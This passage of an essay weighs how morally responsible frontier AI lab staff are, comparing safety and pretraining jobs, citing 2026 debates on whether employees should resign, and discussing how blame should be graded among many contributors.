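The review discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation's largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection is no reason to dismiss the advice, much of which discourages people from working at Anthropic.

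A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells research, engineering, policy and operations staff alike that they have rare expertise and influence, which "may disappear soon". The two pieces of advice are compatible, since an engineer may do more harm than a lawyer through daily work but have an equally good chance to speak up.

### Do safety jobs speed up the race as well?

If safety staff also help a lab build dangerous models faster, pretraining engineers are less of a special case than 80,000 Hours' advice suggests. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between a model's answers and the lab trains the model on their choices. Researchers developed it largely to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, and 80,000 Hours accepts that it arguably sped up the whole field.

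Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers can't keep up with the engineers who are making models larger and more connected. He says the safety researchers' methods help companies sell products, and their studies of dangerous abilities may give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can also move safety researchers to other work. He adds that a lab that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic people, win over politicians and attract customers.

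The point about recruitment has some support. After Jan Leike left OpenAI for a similar job at Anthropic, Fortune (2024) suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in the competition for staff. But labs that compete for recruits by being more careful are doing what Amodei hopes for in his race to the top, so Ellen's objection is convincing only where the commitment is mostly for show. 80,000 Hours told Ellen that it disagreed with him, and that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some of its readers.

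By late 2026, the argument had moved on to whether safety staff should resign. Bengio (2026) wrote to lab researchers that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He asked people who truly prioritise safety to leave, but said he was not judging those who stay and directed his criticism at the chief executives. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safe AI, which he told his readers lacks "time, and people like you".

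Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, took the other side in *Against SURA* (2026). He uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies should stop even if others continue, and that their worried employees should quit, whatever their job. He would prefer a global pause. But if the world fails to agree on one, he thinks the best remaining plan is for careful companies to get ahead, stop shortly before superintelligence, and use the time their lead gives them to make it safe. That plan needs strong alignment teams, so he thinks persuading those teams to leave is a mistake.

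Alexander's fallback plan would justify pretraining work as well as safety research, because the plan requires a company to have a lead, and its pretraining engineers create that lead. They are as necessary to the plan as the people who use the lead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks that building dangerous AI first in order to make it safe amounts in practice to trying to win the race, however thoughtful the people doing it are.

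Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he calls Alexander's strongest point, that the world will probably not agree to a pause and a fallback therefore matters. But what is true of the world may not be true of one employee. Mowshowitz also expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls to stop would help even the fallback plan. An engineer who wants to rely on Alexander's plan should at least check that her lab has such a plan, including a point at which it would stop, because otherwise she is only helping it get ahead.

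Geoffrey Irving separates the jobs more clearly in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). He proposes that a lab could stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. The lab would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause. Irving treats large training runs as the main danger and product work as acceptable, while 80,000 Hours discourages product jobs along with scaling jobs. Both positions make sense, because selling an existing model doesn't make it more capable, but in a lab that is still racing, the revenue pays for a successor.

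A common defence of taking safety jobs applies equally well to pretraining jobs. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a worried applicant turns down an alignment job at a lab, someone just as skilled but less worried will take it. He admits in a footnote that the same reasoning might also support doing frontier research, and that he has no clear-cut answer.

A better answer is that some jobs give a worried person more opportunity to act on their concerns than others. Halberstadt says an alignment researcher can choose work that may still help with far more capable models, instead of patching the faults of the current one. A pretraining engineer has fewer such choices, because a worried engineer and a careless one both succeed by producing a more capable model. She can insist on secure storage or help filter dangerous data, but those are small parts of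 most pretraining jobs.

Safety staff may also find it harder than other people to criticise the labs. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) says that people who worry about AI are too strongly drawn to working with the companies, and gives the example of junior safety researchers who are cautious about criticising them. He has also heard of people who apply for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a lab job. His evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people with "safety" in their job title aren't necessarily restraining the lab.

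Three people who left Anthropic at about the same time in 2026 had done different jobs there but came to similar conclusions. One was Coxon, who worked on pretraining and whose statement appears in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). Benton's *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes safety researchers who felt they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or carry on and "risk participating in enormous harm themselves".

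The third, Zarkesh, had led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he says he believes that Anthropic was founded sincerely and hires altruistic people. But if those people think the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. He describes how the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable.

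People who resign are not typical of those who stay, and Carlsmith joined the company despite sharing much of the critics' view. But anyone at a lab can use the excuse Zarkesh describes, whatever their job. Everyone who helps keep the company ahead is contributing to something that is either good or reckless, and that includes a safety researcher whose work mainly helps get the next model released.

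The safety jobs still seem better on balance, at least where the work would be useful outside the lab or could stop a dangerous release. Speeding up AI is the purpose of most pretraining work but only a side effect of some safety research. This difference depends on the work itself, so a researcher who moves to a safety team but continues to make models more marketable is not much less to blame than before.

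### Does grading let everyone off?

Grading blame by job gives almost everyone someone else to blame. The specialist can blame the evaluator for not stopping the release, and the evaluator, who had to test the model, can blame the specialist for training it. Each is right about the other's wrong and can choose to talk only about that one. Both can also blame the chief executive, who can blame a rival.

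The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. Frontier labs have the same problem. If critics divided the blame for Llama 3 equally among the more than 500 people whom Meta credited, each would get less than 0.2%, a share small enough to ignore.

Some critics would prefer a simple rule that nobody should help build something that may kill everyone. Kutz's view that people are accountable for what they take part in, regardless of whether they make a difference, supports such a rule. A simple rule is also harder to interpret in one's own favour. An engineer who has to estimate the centrality, proximity and irreversibility of her own work may judge each too leniently, especially if her salary depends on the answer.

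Blaming everyone equally can protect the powerful. Hannah Arendt, who wrote about guilt in Germany after the Second World War, complained that saying "we are all guilty" had mostly helped the people who really were guilty. If everyone at a lab is equally to blame, the chief executive is no more to blame than the technician who replaces broken chips. Yet Amodei could move more than 100 people to other work, which the technician could not have done. Even Kutz holds the people in charge more accountable than their staff.

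The objection is strongest against the idea that people share out a fixed amount of blame, which isn't how Lepora and Goodin treat it. In the worked score, the two contributions to wrong A are 0.55 and 0.27, and they need not add up to 1. If the lab hired a second careless evaluator, the first might become less central, but the specialist's proximity and irreversibility would stay the same. An executive's terrible behavior doesn't make an engineer's own conduct any better, unless the executive deceived or threatened her.

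Their threshold for responsibility also applies before anyone is graded, so "others did more" is no reason to say nothing. People can still be tempted to choose numbers that flatter them, so the wrong should be named first, and someone other than the person being graded should estimate the numbers.

80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense moral case for avoiding harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway. An ordinary engineer with a low score can't dismiss that case by showing that a specialist matters more.

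Grades of responsibility are useful for matching what we ask of people to the power they have. Critics can reasonably ask an executive to cancel a reckless run, and an evaluator to refuse to approve a dangerous model and explain why in writing. They can ask a pretraining specialist to find out what precautions the lab has taken before she helps start the run, and to refuse to help if the precautions are plainly inadequate. If a technician has a family to support and no access to the test results, they might ask only that he report what he sees.
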